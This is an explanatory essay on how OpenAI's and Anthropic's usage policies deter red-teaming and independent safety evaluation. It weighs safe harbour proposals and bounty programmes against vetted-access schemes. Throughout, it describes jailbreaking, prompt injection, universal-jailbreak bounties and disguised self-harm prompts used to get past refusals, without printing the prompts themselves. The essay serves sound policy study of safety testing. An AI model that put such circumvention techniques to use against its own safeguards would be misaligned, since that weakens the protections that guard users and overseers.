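# How restrictive AI usage policies deter safety research, red-teaming and independent evaluation

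## What AI usage policies forbid and whom they affect

People who use a company's publicly available AI model agree to a contract, the terms of service, by opening an account or simply by using the product. The part of the contract called the usage policy lists permitted and forbidden uses of the model. Most of the list concerns plain misuse, such as fraud or weapons-making, but some clauses also cover ordinary safety testing: asking a model for harmful material, trying to get past its safeguards, and sending it questions in bulk. The wording seldom distinguishes people who do this to find and report flaws from people who want the harmful material.

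Red-teaming is testing that deliberately tries to make a model fail or cause harm, to find its flaws. Good-faith research is a wider term for any testing meant to find and report flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. Counting how often a chatbot gives wrong medical advice is good-faith research, but hardly red-teaming. Independent evaluation is testing of a released model by people whom the developer neither employs nor selects. A chilling effect occurs when a rule aimed at something else, or uncertainty about such a rule, deters lawful or beneficial activity. This can happen without a lawsuit or the company's knowledge, for example when a researcher reads a clause, cannot tell whether it covers her project and picks another topic.

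### Employees, invited testers and outsiders

A developer's public usage policy affects some testers more than others. It barely matters to the developer's own staff, who test on its instructions, mostly before release. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a voluntary disclosure, describes such risk assessment at every stage from pre-training to product development.

When a developer invites outside testers, it chooses them and sets the conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", meaning a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five biological-safety questions without triggering moderation. OpenAI drew the participants from a vetted list and from new applicants. They were exempt from the ban on jailbreaking, but a non-disclosure agreement covered their prompts, the model's answers and all findings,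 so they could not publish freely. OpenAI kept these terms when it moved the programme to GPT-5.6. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those it accepts sign the agreement.

Academics, journalists, charities and hobbyists who test a model without the developer's invitation have no agreement with the developer beyond the public terms. Only their work counts as independent evaluation in the strict sense, so the usage policy affects that kind of testing most.

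### How the documents fit together

Individuals who use ChatGPT accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which bind them to the usage policies, a publication policy and any other guidelines OpenAI makes available. Europeans have a separate version. Businesses have their own agreement, as do developers who use the API (the channel through which software sends prompts to a model). OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add rules for particular features and prevail over the main agreement where the two conflict.

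Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has similarly layered terms. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) incorporate the usage policy, while commercial terms govern API keys. The *Usage Policy*, in the version effective 12 November 2026, applies to "anyone who submits inputs", including people who reach Claude through a cloud provider or another company's app. A tester who has never opened an Anthropic account can therefore break Anthropic's rules by probing a retailer's chatbot that runs on Claude. *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Marks & Clerk, warns that a company with a customer-facing chatbot may be exposed to the behaviour of its own users. That exposure gives the company a reason to shut out testers whom Anthropic might have tolerated.

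Anthropic and OpenAI both revised their usage policies in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, presents most of the changes as clarifications. The changes include a consolidated section on deceptive campaigns, new examples for Claude's longer and more independent work, controls for when Claude operates physical equipment, and a rule against abusing the models. OpenAI followed on 21 October with a version effective 20 November. Its *We're updating our Usage Policies* lists the main topics as training rival models, protecting minors, high-stakes uses, national security, and intermediaries that resell access.

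Google, Meta, xAI and Midjourney write their own terms, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies don't determine what a tester may do on those four companies' systems. The concern is still industry-wide, and much of the case for protecting testers is based on a 2024 comparison of seven companies' policies.

### The clauses that catch testers

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing". The second phrase appears without a definition in a list that also includes terrorism and real-money gambling, and it covers safety testing as such, whatever the prompts contain. The phrase was already in an October 2025 copy of the policies.

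Anthropic forbids users to intentionally bypass guardrails without its prior authorization, including "by instructing the model to produce harmful outputs". Its examples are jailbreaking (wording a prompt so that the model stops refusing) and prompt injection (planting instructions in material that a model will read). It does not ban safety testing in general.

The two policies treat harmful content differently, which matters for testers. OpenAI bars "suicide, self-harm, or disordered eating promotion or facilitation", which concerns the effect of a use. Anthropic also bars promoting or facilitating self-harm, but it gives "soliciting methods" as an example, which describes a kind of question that a tester and a desperate person can ask in exactly the same words.

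OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict training other models on their models' outputs. OpenAI's policies ban this only for models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own, but the ban also covers scores, labels and rankings that someone else uses in training, and evaluation outputs that somebody later supplies for that purpose. A research group that releases its test answers as a dataset therefore has to consider who will download it. Anthropic's clause is broader. It requires prior authorization to use outputs "to train an AI model", whether that model is a competitor to Claude or a small program that flags dangerous answers.

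Reverse engineering means working out how a product is built by examining it from the outside. OpenAI's terms forbid attempts to "discover the source code or underlying components" of its services, including its models, except where the law overrides the restriction. Anthropic's consumer terms have a similar clause with the same exception. Neither document specifies how much a researcher may infer about a model from its answers before this counts as reverse engineering. OpenAI's 2026 usage policies also ban extracting "protected reasoning" by circumventing safeguards, which is relevant to anyone who studies whether a model's hidden reasoning matches the explanation it gives.

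Some terms also restrict automated querying. OpenAI tells individual users not to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". Anthropic bars access "through automated or non-human means" unless it goes through an API key or Anthropic explicitly permits it. Since a serious evaluation needs hundreds or thousands of prompts, these clauses push testers towards the API. But the public uses the chat product, where a developer can give the same model different instructions and filters, so API results may not hold there.

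Geographic restrictions exclude some testers altogether. Anthropic publishes a list of supported regions and forbids people to access its services from elsewhere or help others do so, so a researcher in London may not lend her account to a co-author in an unsupported country. According to Business Today, the October update also clarified that Claude is unavailable to certain entities controlled by owners in unsupported regions. OpenAI's terms exclude countries under US embargo. They also forbid inputs containing information that requires a government licence to export, which could restrict specialists who write test questions about nuclear or chemical weapons.

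### Exceptions, and who grants them

OpenAI's usage policies allow users to employ its models for "research, software development, model evaluation and benchmarking", among other things, "within these boundaries". This sentence probably doesn't affect the ban on unsolicited safety testing. It appears in the section on training other models, and seems intended to reassure developers that ordinary benchmarking will not count as building a competitor. A tester could argue that it is a general permission that covers safety testing, but the more specific rule usually prevails in such disputes.

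The same policies let OpenAI grant case-by-case exceptions to "specific partners", based on the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. Each exception covers only that partner. For business customers, OpenAI's 2025 services agreement adds a "Permitted Exception" to the ban on using outputs to develop competing models.

Outside researchers can also look for protection in bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI writes on its disclosure page that it values "hackers acting in good faith", and in its security bounty rules it promises a safe harbour, meaning protection for researchers who keep to stated conditions. The November 2025 version of those rules is hard to apply to model testing. OpenAI declares jailbreaks and harmful answers "strictly out of scope", sends reports of them to a separate form, and tells researchers to respect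 out-of-scope systems, but it also promises the safe harbour for "model issues research conducted in accordance with this policy". Out of scope may mean only that OpenAI will not pay. The bounty rules also take precedence over other agreements where they are inconsistent, so a jailbreak researcher could try to argue that they override the usage policies. The argument is decent, but a researcher would have to be confident in it to risk losing their account.

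OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty programme for safety flaws in March. It covered attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a user's AI agent, provided that the attack works at least half the time. It excluded jailbreaks, and OpenAI directed people interested in those to private campaigns that require an application. According to SecurityWeek, the programme follows the rules of OpenAI's security bounty, with several additions.

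Most of Anthropic's exceptions require its prior authorization. The jailbreaking clause sets no criteria for granting it and no deadline for an answer. Anthropic also runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which eligible applicants can get safeguards adjusted for work that would otherwise be blocked automatically. It may also write different restrictions into contracts with government customers, and a state testing body might get an exception that way.

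One exception in the policy leaves the decision to someone other than Anthropic. It allows security research on systems that the user owns, with the owner's authorization, or within an authorized bounty or disclosure programme, so long as the law permits it. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) had already endorsed looking for vulnerabilities with the owner's consent. However, the exception concerns using Claude to test other systems. Anthropic owns Claude, so anyone who wants to test Claude itself must still ask Anthropic for authorization.

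The new rule against "sustained and needless" cruelty towards models has a looser exemption. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports, citing Anthropic's announcement, that the rule does not apply to "model testing and research", but the clause itself does not include those words. A tester who subjects Claude to hours of hostility to see how it behaves must rely on the announcement, or argue that the test is not "needless".

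### From refusal to lawsuit

Enforcement usually begins inside the conversation, when the model or a filter refuses a request. Anthropic states that triggering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", which offers some reassurance to red-teamers, who trigger blocks as part of their work. Claude can also end a conversation with a persistently abusive user, and Anthropic calls this the main means of enforcing the cruelty rule.

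A safeguard can also weaken or reroute an answer without notifying the user. Anthropic reserves the right to "limit" outputs as well as block them, and the sentence does not require it to disclose when it does so. Testers can account for refusals in their statistics because they can see them, but an answer weakened by a hidden safeguard looks like the model's true ability.

After that, the measures apply to the account. Anthropic may "warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" access. Warnings and limits appear to have been added in 2026, according to ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of companies' terms whose summaries no human checks. Anthropic does not commit to starting with the mildest measure, and it can act if it suspects that a user "may have violated" the policy. OpenAI's terms instead require it to determine that the user broke the rules or that the use could cause risk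 or harm. Both companies offer an appeal, which they decide themselves.

A ban can affect people other than the person who receives it. Anthropic forbids getting around a ban through a different account and giving a banned person access. If one member of a five-person laboratory project were banned, the other four would have to keep that colleague from using Claude. Both developers also report child sexual abuse material to outside bodies, so they don't fully control the consequences, and neither company's reporting clause has an exception for testers.

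Developers' last resort is legal action. OpenAI's terms send most disputes to private arbitration but allow it to ask a court directly for an order against "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services". Organizations, which would include universities, must cover OpenAI's costs from third-party claims that arise from their use or from a breach of the terms. Anthropic's consumer terms go further and make individuals liable for losses and lawyers' fees from an "alleged breach", while capping Anthropic's own liability at $100 or six months of the user's payments, whichever is greater. Under OpenAI's terms, failing to enforce a provision does not waive the company's right to enforce it later, so a tester gains no contractual protection from years of tolerance. Developers have suspended some researchers' accounts but seldom sue, and whether a court would uphold these clauses against a good-faith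 tester is a separate question.

### An example: 500 prompts about self-harm

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a chatbot gives self-harm instructions. It plans to send 500 prompts, score the answers and publish the results. The team works in a supported country, and the developer has not invited it to run the test. The table gives the most natural reading of the policies for each step separately.

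| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Each member opens an account in their own name | Allowed | Allowed |
| A script sends the prompts through the consumer website | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A script sends the prompts through the API | Allowed as a method | Allowed as a method |
| The prompts ask plainly for self-harm methods | Forbidden as "unsolicited safety testing", with room for argument | Unclear, leaning towards forbidden |
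| The prompts disguise the request to get past a refusal | Forbidden without approval | Forbidden without authorization |
| People score the answers | Allowed | Allowed |
| The team trains a scoring program on the answers | Unclear | Forbidden without authorization |
| The team publishes how often the model complied | Allowed | Unclear |
| The team publishes the harmful answers in full | Unclear | Unclear |

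Even the work in the first row could conflict with account rules. Both developers forbid sharing an account, so each member needs their own. But Anthropic also bars using multiple accounts to generate "identical or similar inputs" in violation of its policy, and five colleagues dividing 500 similar prompts among themselves could appear to be doing this. Using the API under a single institutional arrangement avoids most of the problem.

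A team might test a model by asking it directly for self-harm methods, without trying to get around its safeguards. OpenAI's wording on self-harm is probably no obstacle, because checking whether a model refuses does not promote or facilitate self-harm. The obstacle is that the test is unsolicited. At Anthropic, the general permission to test is less in doubt, but "soliciting methods" describes the prompts rather exactly, and the guardrail clause mentions instructing the model to produce harmful outputs. The team can reply that a direct question bypasses nothing, because either the model refuses and the guardrail has held, or it answers and there was no guardrail in the way. That seems right as a matter of language. It would also mean that the most useful finding, that a model gives instructions to anyone who asks, is the one the team could obtain most safely. A cautious university lawyer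 might still advise writing to Anthropic first.

The part of the study that uses disguised prompts is a clearer case, because it breaks both policies unless the researchers have permission. Many evaluations include such prompts because people in distress do not always phrase a request plainly, and a safeguard that fails under slight rewording is weak.

When a team scores a model's answers, the restrictions depend on whether it only judges the answers or also trains on them. Anthropic's clause covers any AI model, so a program that learns from Claude's answers to recognize dangerous ones needs authorization. OpenAI's clause covers substitutes for its models or services. OpenAI offers a moderation tool that flags harmful text, and it is unclear whether the team's program would count as a substitute for that tool.

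OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*, an old text that still refers to GPT-3, welcomes research publications about the API and asks researchers to report safety problems immediately. It forbids social media posts containing content that violates OpenAI's content rules, so the team could post its percentages but not the worst answers. It sets no such limit for research papers. However, the policy does not lift the ban on the testing itself, so the team may be free to publish findings from a test it was not allowed to run. If the team relies on the bounty's safe harbour to cover the test, it must also keep vulnerability details confidential until OpenAI authorizes their release, which OpenAI aims to do within 90 days of the report.

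Anthropic's consumer terms have no rule on research publications, but they forbid using the service for conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". A paper showing that Claude gives self-harm instructions would harm Anthropic's reputation, and stronger evidence would do more harm. The wording therefore covers such a paper, though the drafters probably didn't have one in mind. The same terms assign Anthropic's rights in the outputs to the user "subject to your compliance", so a research team that broke the terms while prompting Claude could also find its right to reproduce the answers in doubt.

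## The case for protecting good-faith testing by default

A university team that wants to run adversarial prompts on ChatGPT or Claude has to ask the developer first. In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and 21 colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that developers instead promise in advance not to sue or suspend people who test released models in good faith. A developer could still investigate suspected abuse, but it would no longer be the only judge of the tester's conduct.

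Their case starts with real flaws that outsiders had already found in products with millions of users. GPT-4 answered harmful requests that researchers had translated into languages with little training data. Customers could remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning the model (training it further on their own examples) through the developer's API. Other teams extracted private data from chatbots or wrote jailbreaks that worked on several models. The developers may already have known about some of these flaws. A good deal of this testing also went on while the terms prohibited it.

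Longpre and colleagues doubt that developers' own safety teams can do this work alone. The teams are small compared with a worldwide user base, and a team is unlikely to notice that a safeguard fails in a language none of its members speaks. Outsiders usually cannot reproduce the internal tests that companies publish. Inviting outside testers helps, but a company that picks its own examiners has a conflict of interest, which is a familiar problem in financial auditing.

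AI developers can also keep critics out more easily than earlier technology companies could. Anyone can use a search engine without an account, and posts on many social networks are public. A chatbot's answers are private, and testers need an account to use most leading models. Developers wrote their terms to deter malicious users, but those users have little reason to obey them. A careful researcher has more reason to comply, because she could lose an account she may need for all her other work.

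Meta and Anthropic promised to protect good-faith research but reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Each company would therefore judge the motives of researchers whose findings had embarrassed it.

Many of the companies had already endorsed outside testing in principle. The voluntary commitments they signed at the White House in July 2023 included encouraging third parties to find and report flaws. In the Stanford University policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) called the follow-through uneven.

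### Seven developers in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers to see what a tester could rely on. Their comparison is now out of date, since it covers models as old as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The table shows the parts on legal protection and enforcement.

| Developer and system | Legal protection for testers | Explained how it enforced its policy | Gave reasons for a block | Offered an appeal |
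|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Security research and some model safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google, Gemini | None recorded | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | Security research, at its sole discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection, Inflection-1 | None | No | Partly | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Security research, at its sole discretion | No | No | No |
| Midjourney, version 6 | None | No | No | Yes |
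| Cohere, Command | Stress testing allowed, without a legal promise | No | No | No |

The comparison's entry for Google is doubtful. It records no safe harbour, but elsewhere in the paper Longpre and colleagues name Google among the companies that have one, and the 2025 brief says Google offers legal protection for security research. This doesn't change the main finding that none of the seven companies offered testers full protection for studying everything a model might do wrong.

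Longpre and his co-authors concluded, from their own experience and conversations with colleagues, that researchers had adapted to this by concentrating on Meta's Llama and OpenAI's models. Researchers can download Llama and test it on their own machines, without an account that anyone could close. OpenAI's models were popular and easy to reach through the API, and enforcement was often lax. If that impression is right, less accessible products got less outside scrutiny, whether or not they were safer.

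### The legal safe harbour, clause by clause

The first of the two proposed commitments is a legal safe harbour. The developer promises not to bring or threaten legal action against anyone who does good-faith research and follows its vulnerability disclosure policy, the rules for how outsiders report flaws. The ban on threats also matters because a lawyer's letter alone can end a small project. Four more specific promises follow.

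The developer will not bring a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) for circumventing its protections. Section 1201 of this American law lets companies sue people who get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A developer might argue that its filters are such measures and that a jailbreak circumvents them.

Under the clause, the developer will treat the research as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American anti-hacking law, and under similar state laws. The CFAA allows lawsuits over access to a computer without authorization or beyond what was authorized. Since a computer's owner can give authorization, a clear statement from the developer removes most of the basis for such a lawsuit. Lawyers disagree about whether tricking a model counts as hacking, and the clause spares the researcher from having to settle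 that question in court.

The developer also waives any restriction in its terms and usage policies that would prohibit the research, but only for that research. Without this waiver, a developer that gave up its claims under both statutes could still sue for breach of contract. In the example of the 500 prompts about self-harm, the waiver would permit the disguised prompts at any developer that adopted it. It would probably also cover the script that sends prompts through the consumer website.

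Finally, if someone else takes the researcher to court, the developer will take steps to make it known that the research was done in good faith. This helps the researcher, but the developer doesn't promise to pay legal fees or damages.

The most important condition, according to Longpre and colleagues, is that the developer must not be the only one who decides what counts as good faith. Otherwise it could withdraw all four promises by calling the researcher dishonest.

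They describe the legal risk as more than theoretical, but the evidence is mixed. Companies have used the CFAA against security researchers, and researchers sought and won an exemption from DMCA restrictions that hampered their work. The example from generative AI is less direct. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI sought to have the suit dismissed, alleging that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to build its case. This shows that a developer is willing to describe unwelcome prompting as hacking. But OpenAI was defending itself against a large company, not suing a university team for reporting a flaw.

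Most of this wording was already standard in computer security. Companies that adopt *Safe Harbor*, a free template from the disclose.io project, agree to treat security research as authorized, give up circumvention claims and waive conflicting terms of service. OpenAI bases its security bounty rules on disclose.io. Longpre and colleagues want the same protection to cover testing for any behaviour that a usage policy disallows, including hate speech, misinformation and instructions for self-harm.

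### The technical safe harbour

A promise not to sue does little for a researcher whose account the developer has closed, and closing accounts is the penalty developers actually use. The second commitment therefore concerns accounts. Its wording is softer. The developer makes "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts engaged in good-faith research, and takes on four duties:

- It does not limit research on the ground that the research may be against the company's interests.
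- It runs a research access programme with independent, transparent and timely review of proposals.
- It offers a transparent appeal when it restricts an account for alleged misuse.
- It reinstates the account if it turns out to have penalized good-faith research.

The duty not to limit unwelcome research conflicts most plainly with current terms, such as Anthropic's clause on reputational harm.

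When a filter flags an account, somebody has to work out whether it belongs to a researcher or an attacker. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. In the first, developers let universities, government bodies or charities decide in advance who gets access. Each organization receives its own API keys, authorizes its own researchers and answers for any misuse traced to those keys. Meta had already done something similar with social media data, using the University of Michigan as the intermediary. Longpre and colleagues recommend building the network of partners through the National AI Research Resource, an American programme that shares computing power and other resources with researchers. They acknowledge that a company could choose very few partners and leave out those critical of it.

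The second way relies on registration and appeals. Researchers file a form with their names, affiliations, API key, timeline and the forbidden topics they intend to explore. If the developer's systems later flag an account without a form, the developer may suspend it. If there is a form, the developer checks whether the account belongs to a recognized institution, whether the violations match the plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules. A developer that still has doubts can suspend the account, but must then give the researcher's organization its reasons. An appeal would ideally go to an impartial reviewer and take about 30 days.

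This procedure is workable, but it no longer protects testers by default. A hobbyist without an institution would fail the first check. Reid Southen might fail it too. He is an artist and co-author of the paper, listed without an affiliation, who tested Midjourney and is the paper's main example of a suspended researcher. The 2025 brief keeps the narrower scope and refers to protecting the accounts of "vetted researchers". The legal safe harbour is still open to anyone who follows the rules, but the technical one is closer to vetted access with an outside reviewer.

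### What the researcher owes in return

Neither safe harbour is unconditional. A researcher who wants the protection takes on duties that Longpre and colleagues carry over from security bounties:

- She tests only the systems that the policy covers.
- She reports flaws promptly and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days after the report. She also keeps them confidential if releasing them would break the law.
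- She does not violate anyone's privacy, disrupt systems, destroy data or make the product worse for other users.
- She does not deliberately access other people's data. If a flaw exposes such data, she stops, reports it at once and deletes her copies.

A limited period of confidentiality gives the developer time to fix the flaw but doesn't let the developer suppress the report indefinitely. OpenAI's bounty rules instead require the researcher to wait for permission to disclose. OpenAI aims to give permission within 90 days, but if it misses that target, the researcher has to keep waiting.

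Disclosure deadlines borrowed from software may fit AI models badly. In its account of its bug bounty, OpenAI argues that model safety problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. A jailbreak may therefore work as well after a 90-day deadline as it did on the first day, and publishing it would both warn the public and give a working method to anyone who wants it. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about whether to publish methods and prompts at all, and their proposal doesn't settle the matter. A sensible researcher might publish the failure rate and withhold the prompt. The difficulty of fixing these problems is a fair reason for OpenAI not to pay for every jailbreak, but a weak reason to keep the right to sue people who report them.

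### Why conduct is judged afterwards

Suppose two people send a chatbot the same disguised request for a way to make a dangerous substance. One reports the answer the next day, shows it to nobody else and publishes her statistics three months later. The other tries to make the substance. Because their prompts are identical, a rule based only on prompts has to permit both or forbid both, but one based on what they did next can protect the first person without protecting the second.

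Longpre and colleagues took this idea from a 2022 proposal by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, to protect research on social media. The protection depends on whether a person meets its conditions, whoever they are, which is why Longpre and colleagues think the legal safe harbour can be open to everyone. Someone who misuses a system and claims to be a researcher has to show, after the fact, a record of careful testing and prompt reporting.

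The drawback is that a researcher cannot be certain she is protected when she starts. According to the 2025 brief, the protection applies only as far as researchers can "subsequently justify their actions in court", and the prospect of having to do so would put some people off by itself. Written rules still reduce the uncertainty, because a university's lawyers can compare a research plan with a list of duties more easily than guess how a company will use its discretion. Klyman and colleagues note that, without an explicit exception, the terms might prevent a project from passing such a review.

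### From an open letter to a standard clause

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter that accompanied the proposal. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes the letter's two requests. The first is a legal safe harbour that would "indemnify" good-faith research. In law, indemnifying someone ordinarily means covering their losses, which is more than the paper's clauses offer. The second is fairer access, with independent reviewers assessing researchers' applications. The letter shows broad support in the field, but it is weaker evidence that the plan is safe, since many signatories were the kind of people it would protect.

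In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre asked the US Congress, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, to protect AI researchers in a pending bill on social media platforms and to expand a Defense Department bounty programme to cover unsafe model behaviour as well as security flaws. By February 2025, the Stanford brief was recommending that governments mandate safe harbours if companies didn't adopt them voluntarily.

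*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, proposes standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than security and include legal safe harbours, and a system for passing reports on to everyone affected. This system addresses a gap in the 2024 plan. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a researcher who reports it to a single developer leaves the rest uninformed.

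HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for other businesses, lists the 2025 paper and the memo to Congress among the recommendations it follows. On 20 January 2026 it launched a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, set out in its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, which its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms "on a limited basis", promises not to take legal action, including over bypassed protections, and offers to confirm the researcher's good faith if someone else sues. The company also promises not to report the researcher, which goes beyond the 2024 clauses.

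To qualify, a researcher must look for a potential flaw or unintended outcome, design the work to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to promote the security or safety of the system or its users. She may not qualify if she withholds findings until the company pays or copies the system to build a competing product. Testing a chatbot for dangerous medical advice easily fits this definition, but showing that an image generator reproduces film stills fits less clearly, because the finding mostly benefits the owners of the films.

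HackerOne's statement covers only research that the tester reports to the company while its programme is active, and it sets no date after which she may publish. It also leaves out the technical safe harbour. A tester could argue that a company that has waived its terms has no reason to suspend her, but the statement gives her no right to appeal a suspension or get her account back.

### What developers have promised so far

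OpenAI acted first. In late January 2024, after reading a draft of the paper, it extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", Longpre and colleagues reported in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They called the result the closest thing to a full legal safe harbour among the seven companies, though they had some doubt about its scope. By November 2025 OpenAI had changed the wording to "model issues research" and mentioned academic safety research only in a separate sentence, which says the company may reward it in "very limited cases". The safe harbour is still in tension with the usage policies' ban on unsolicited safety testing.

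Anthropic had no appeals process in the 2024 comparison but now has one. On its HackerOne page, it still reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. It adds that it will generally presume good faith if the researcher follows the policy, which is better than discretion alone. However, the page covers flaws in infrastructure and code and puts jailbreaks out of scope, though it gives an email address for reporting them.

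After the 2024 paper came out, Anthropic also started paying for jailbreaks. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed biological information, and gives accepted applicants free access to a model for the purpose. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic's terms for ordinary security flaws, such as a hole in its servers, are less restrictive. They support researchers' right to publish and ask only to coordinate the timing, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

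OpenAI also requires testers in its private biological bounty to maintain secrecy, and in July it doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Programmes like these pay for testing of the risks that worry developers most, but the developer chooses the participants and the questions.

Cohere, a Canadian developer, gave the clearest permission. Its usage policy allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" without requiring testers to apply. Testers had to report any forbidden output immediately and could use it only to document the attack responsibly. Cohere made no explicit legal promise about what would happen if it disagreed with a tester. Meta's safe harbour covered attacks that make Llama 2 leak its training data, again at Meta's sole discretion.

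In February 2025 Klyman and colleagues found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. HackerOne's framework has not visibly changed that. Companies that adopt it can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, but neither CyberScoop's report on the launch nor Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* names an adopter. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. Anthropic already runs its bounties through HackerOne, so adopting the text would take little more than deciding to. Among large developers, OpenAI has come closest to the legal half of the proposal with its promise on model issues. No developer's published promise includes the technical half, which consists of independent review and guaranteed reinstatement.

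### Prosecutors, third parties and impostors

A company can give up only its own claims. If a tester makes a model produce someone's private data or a copyrighted image, the person or the studio can still sue her. Similarly, a retailer that adopts HackerOne's text for a chatbot built on Anthropic's model cannot waive Anthropic's terms, so a tester who probes the chatbot would need a promise from both companies. HackerOne states that its text does not bind third parties.

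Longpre and colleagues concede that a private safe harbour covers civil liability but not criminal liability. In some places it is a crime to knowingly generate certain images, whatever the purpose. They recommend that governments issue guidance for red-teaming and legislate where necessary. They cite the US Department of Justice's 2022 policy that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". It was written for security flaws, and a chatbot's tendency to give worse advice to women than to men may not count as one.

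These limits make a company's promise less valuable, but it is still useful. The developer holds the conversation records and controls the account, so it is usually best placed to act against a tester. HackerOne's promise not to report the tester also removes one obvious way a prosecutor might hear of the case.

Researchers already publish many jailbreak papers, so a sceptic may ask whether they need protection. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre reply that much of this work comes from laboratories with direct connections to the companies, and that thousands of less connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. They give no count to support this. Longpre and colleagues collected accounts of abandoned work, but these come from informal conversations among people who had chosen to do safety research anyway.

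Developers also have a more practical worry about confidential information, because the more people they admit, the harder it is to ensure everyone follows the disclosure rules. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this tension but leave it for future work. In their memo, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre report that some companies support a safe harbour but that legal departments tend to avoid the risk. Several companies told the researchers they would not change their practices until the government compelled them to.

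A harder objection to answer is that someone who wants instructions for a weapon could register as a researcher, or claim good faith once caught. The proposal's defenders reply that the claim would fail because the protection requires lawful conduct, prompt reporting and care with the results, so a misuser would gain nothing from the safe harbour. Klyman and colleagues go further in the memo and assert that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks", since foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway.

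The reply is convincing for the legal safe harbour. A person planning an attack is unlikely to be deterred by a contract claim, and would lose the protection as soon as anyone looked at what they did. The reply is weaker for the technical safe harbour. Developers can keep their filters on, but an account that survives repeated violations gets more attempts at defeating them. If one attempt produces a usable recipe for a pathogen, a later finding of bad faith cannot undo the disclosure. The memo's unqualified assurance overlooks this risk. The 2024 paper is more careful, accepting that others may weigh the risks differently and calling for more empirical work on the trade-off. The registration scheme it proposes would lower the risk for biology and similar subjects, but would require researchers to identify themselves and disclose their plans before they begin.

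## The case for broad restrictions with vetted exceptions

A safe harbour lets a tester start work and justify her conduct later, whereas vetted access requires approval first. OpenAI and Anthropic use vetted access for the capabilities that worry them most. They restrict everyone, then loosen the restrictions for people whose identity and purpose they have checked. The best-documented programmes concern cybersecurity, where defenders need many of the same skills as attackers.

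### Why developers restrict first

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026) starts from a sample request, "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from the code's owner trying to repair the flaws or an intruder trying to exploit them. OpenAI concedes that, because of this ambiguity, restrictions have "historically created friction for good-faith work". Longpre and colleagues would judge users by their later conduct, whereas OpenAI tries to find out beforehand who is asking.

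OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) illustrates the worry about capable models. It reports that the company used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work, to find two unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. An attacker could combine them to corrupt memory and escape one of the engine's protective layers. OpenAI reported the flaws to Google, which issued a fix. By its own count, OpenAI also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, which it did not name. Those flaws could give an intruder greater control of a machine. A criminal with the same model could presumably have found some of these flaws and kept them secret.

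Anthropic had a similar fear in April, when it limited its Mythos Preview model to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies because of the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Restricting one company's model doesn't stop an attacker from using another. OpenAI expects many capable models to become widely available soon, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It argues that defenders should get the capabilities first and use the head start to fix their software. The case for vetting therefore depends partly on how long that head start lasts, and it is weak for anything an attacker can already do with a downloaded model.

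A defender of broad terms could add that a precise list of permitted tests would help people who intend misuse. If the terms allowed requests to analyse malicious software but not to write it, a criminal would know to describe his request as analysis. This argument is plausible where nobody checks who the user is. Yet Anthropic publishes which security tasks each level of its vetted programme allows and which documents count as proof. It apparently considers precise permissions safe enough once it has checked the applicant.

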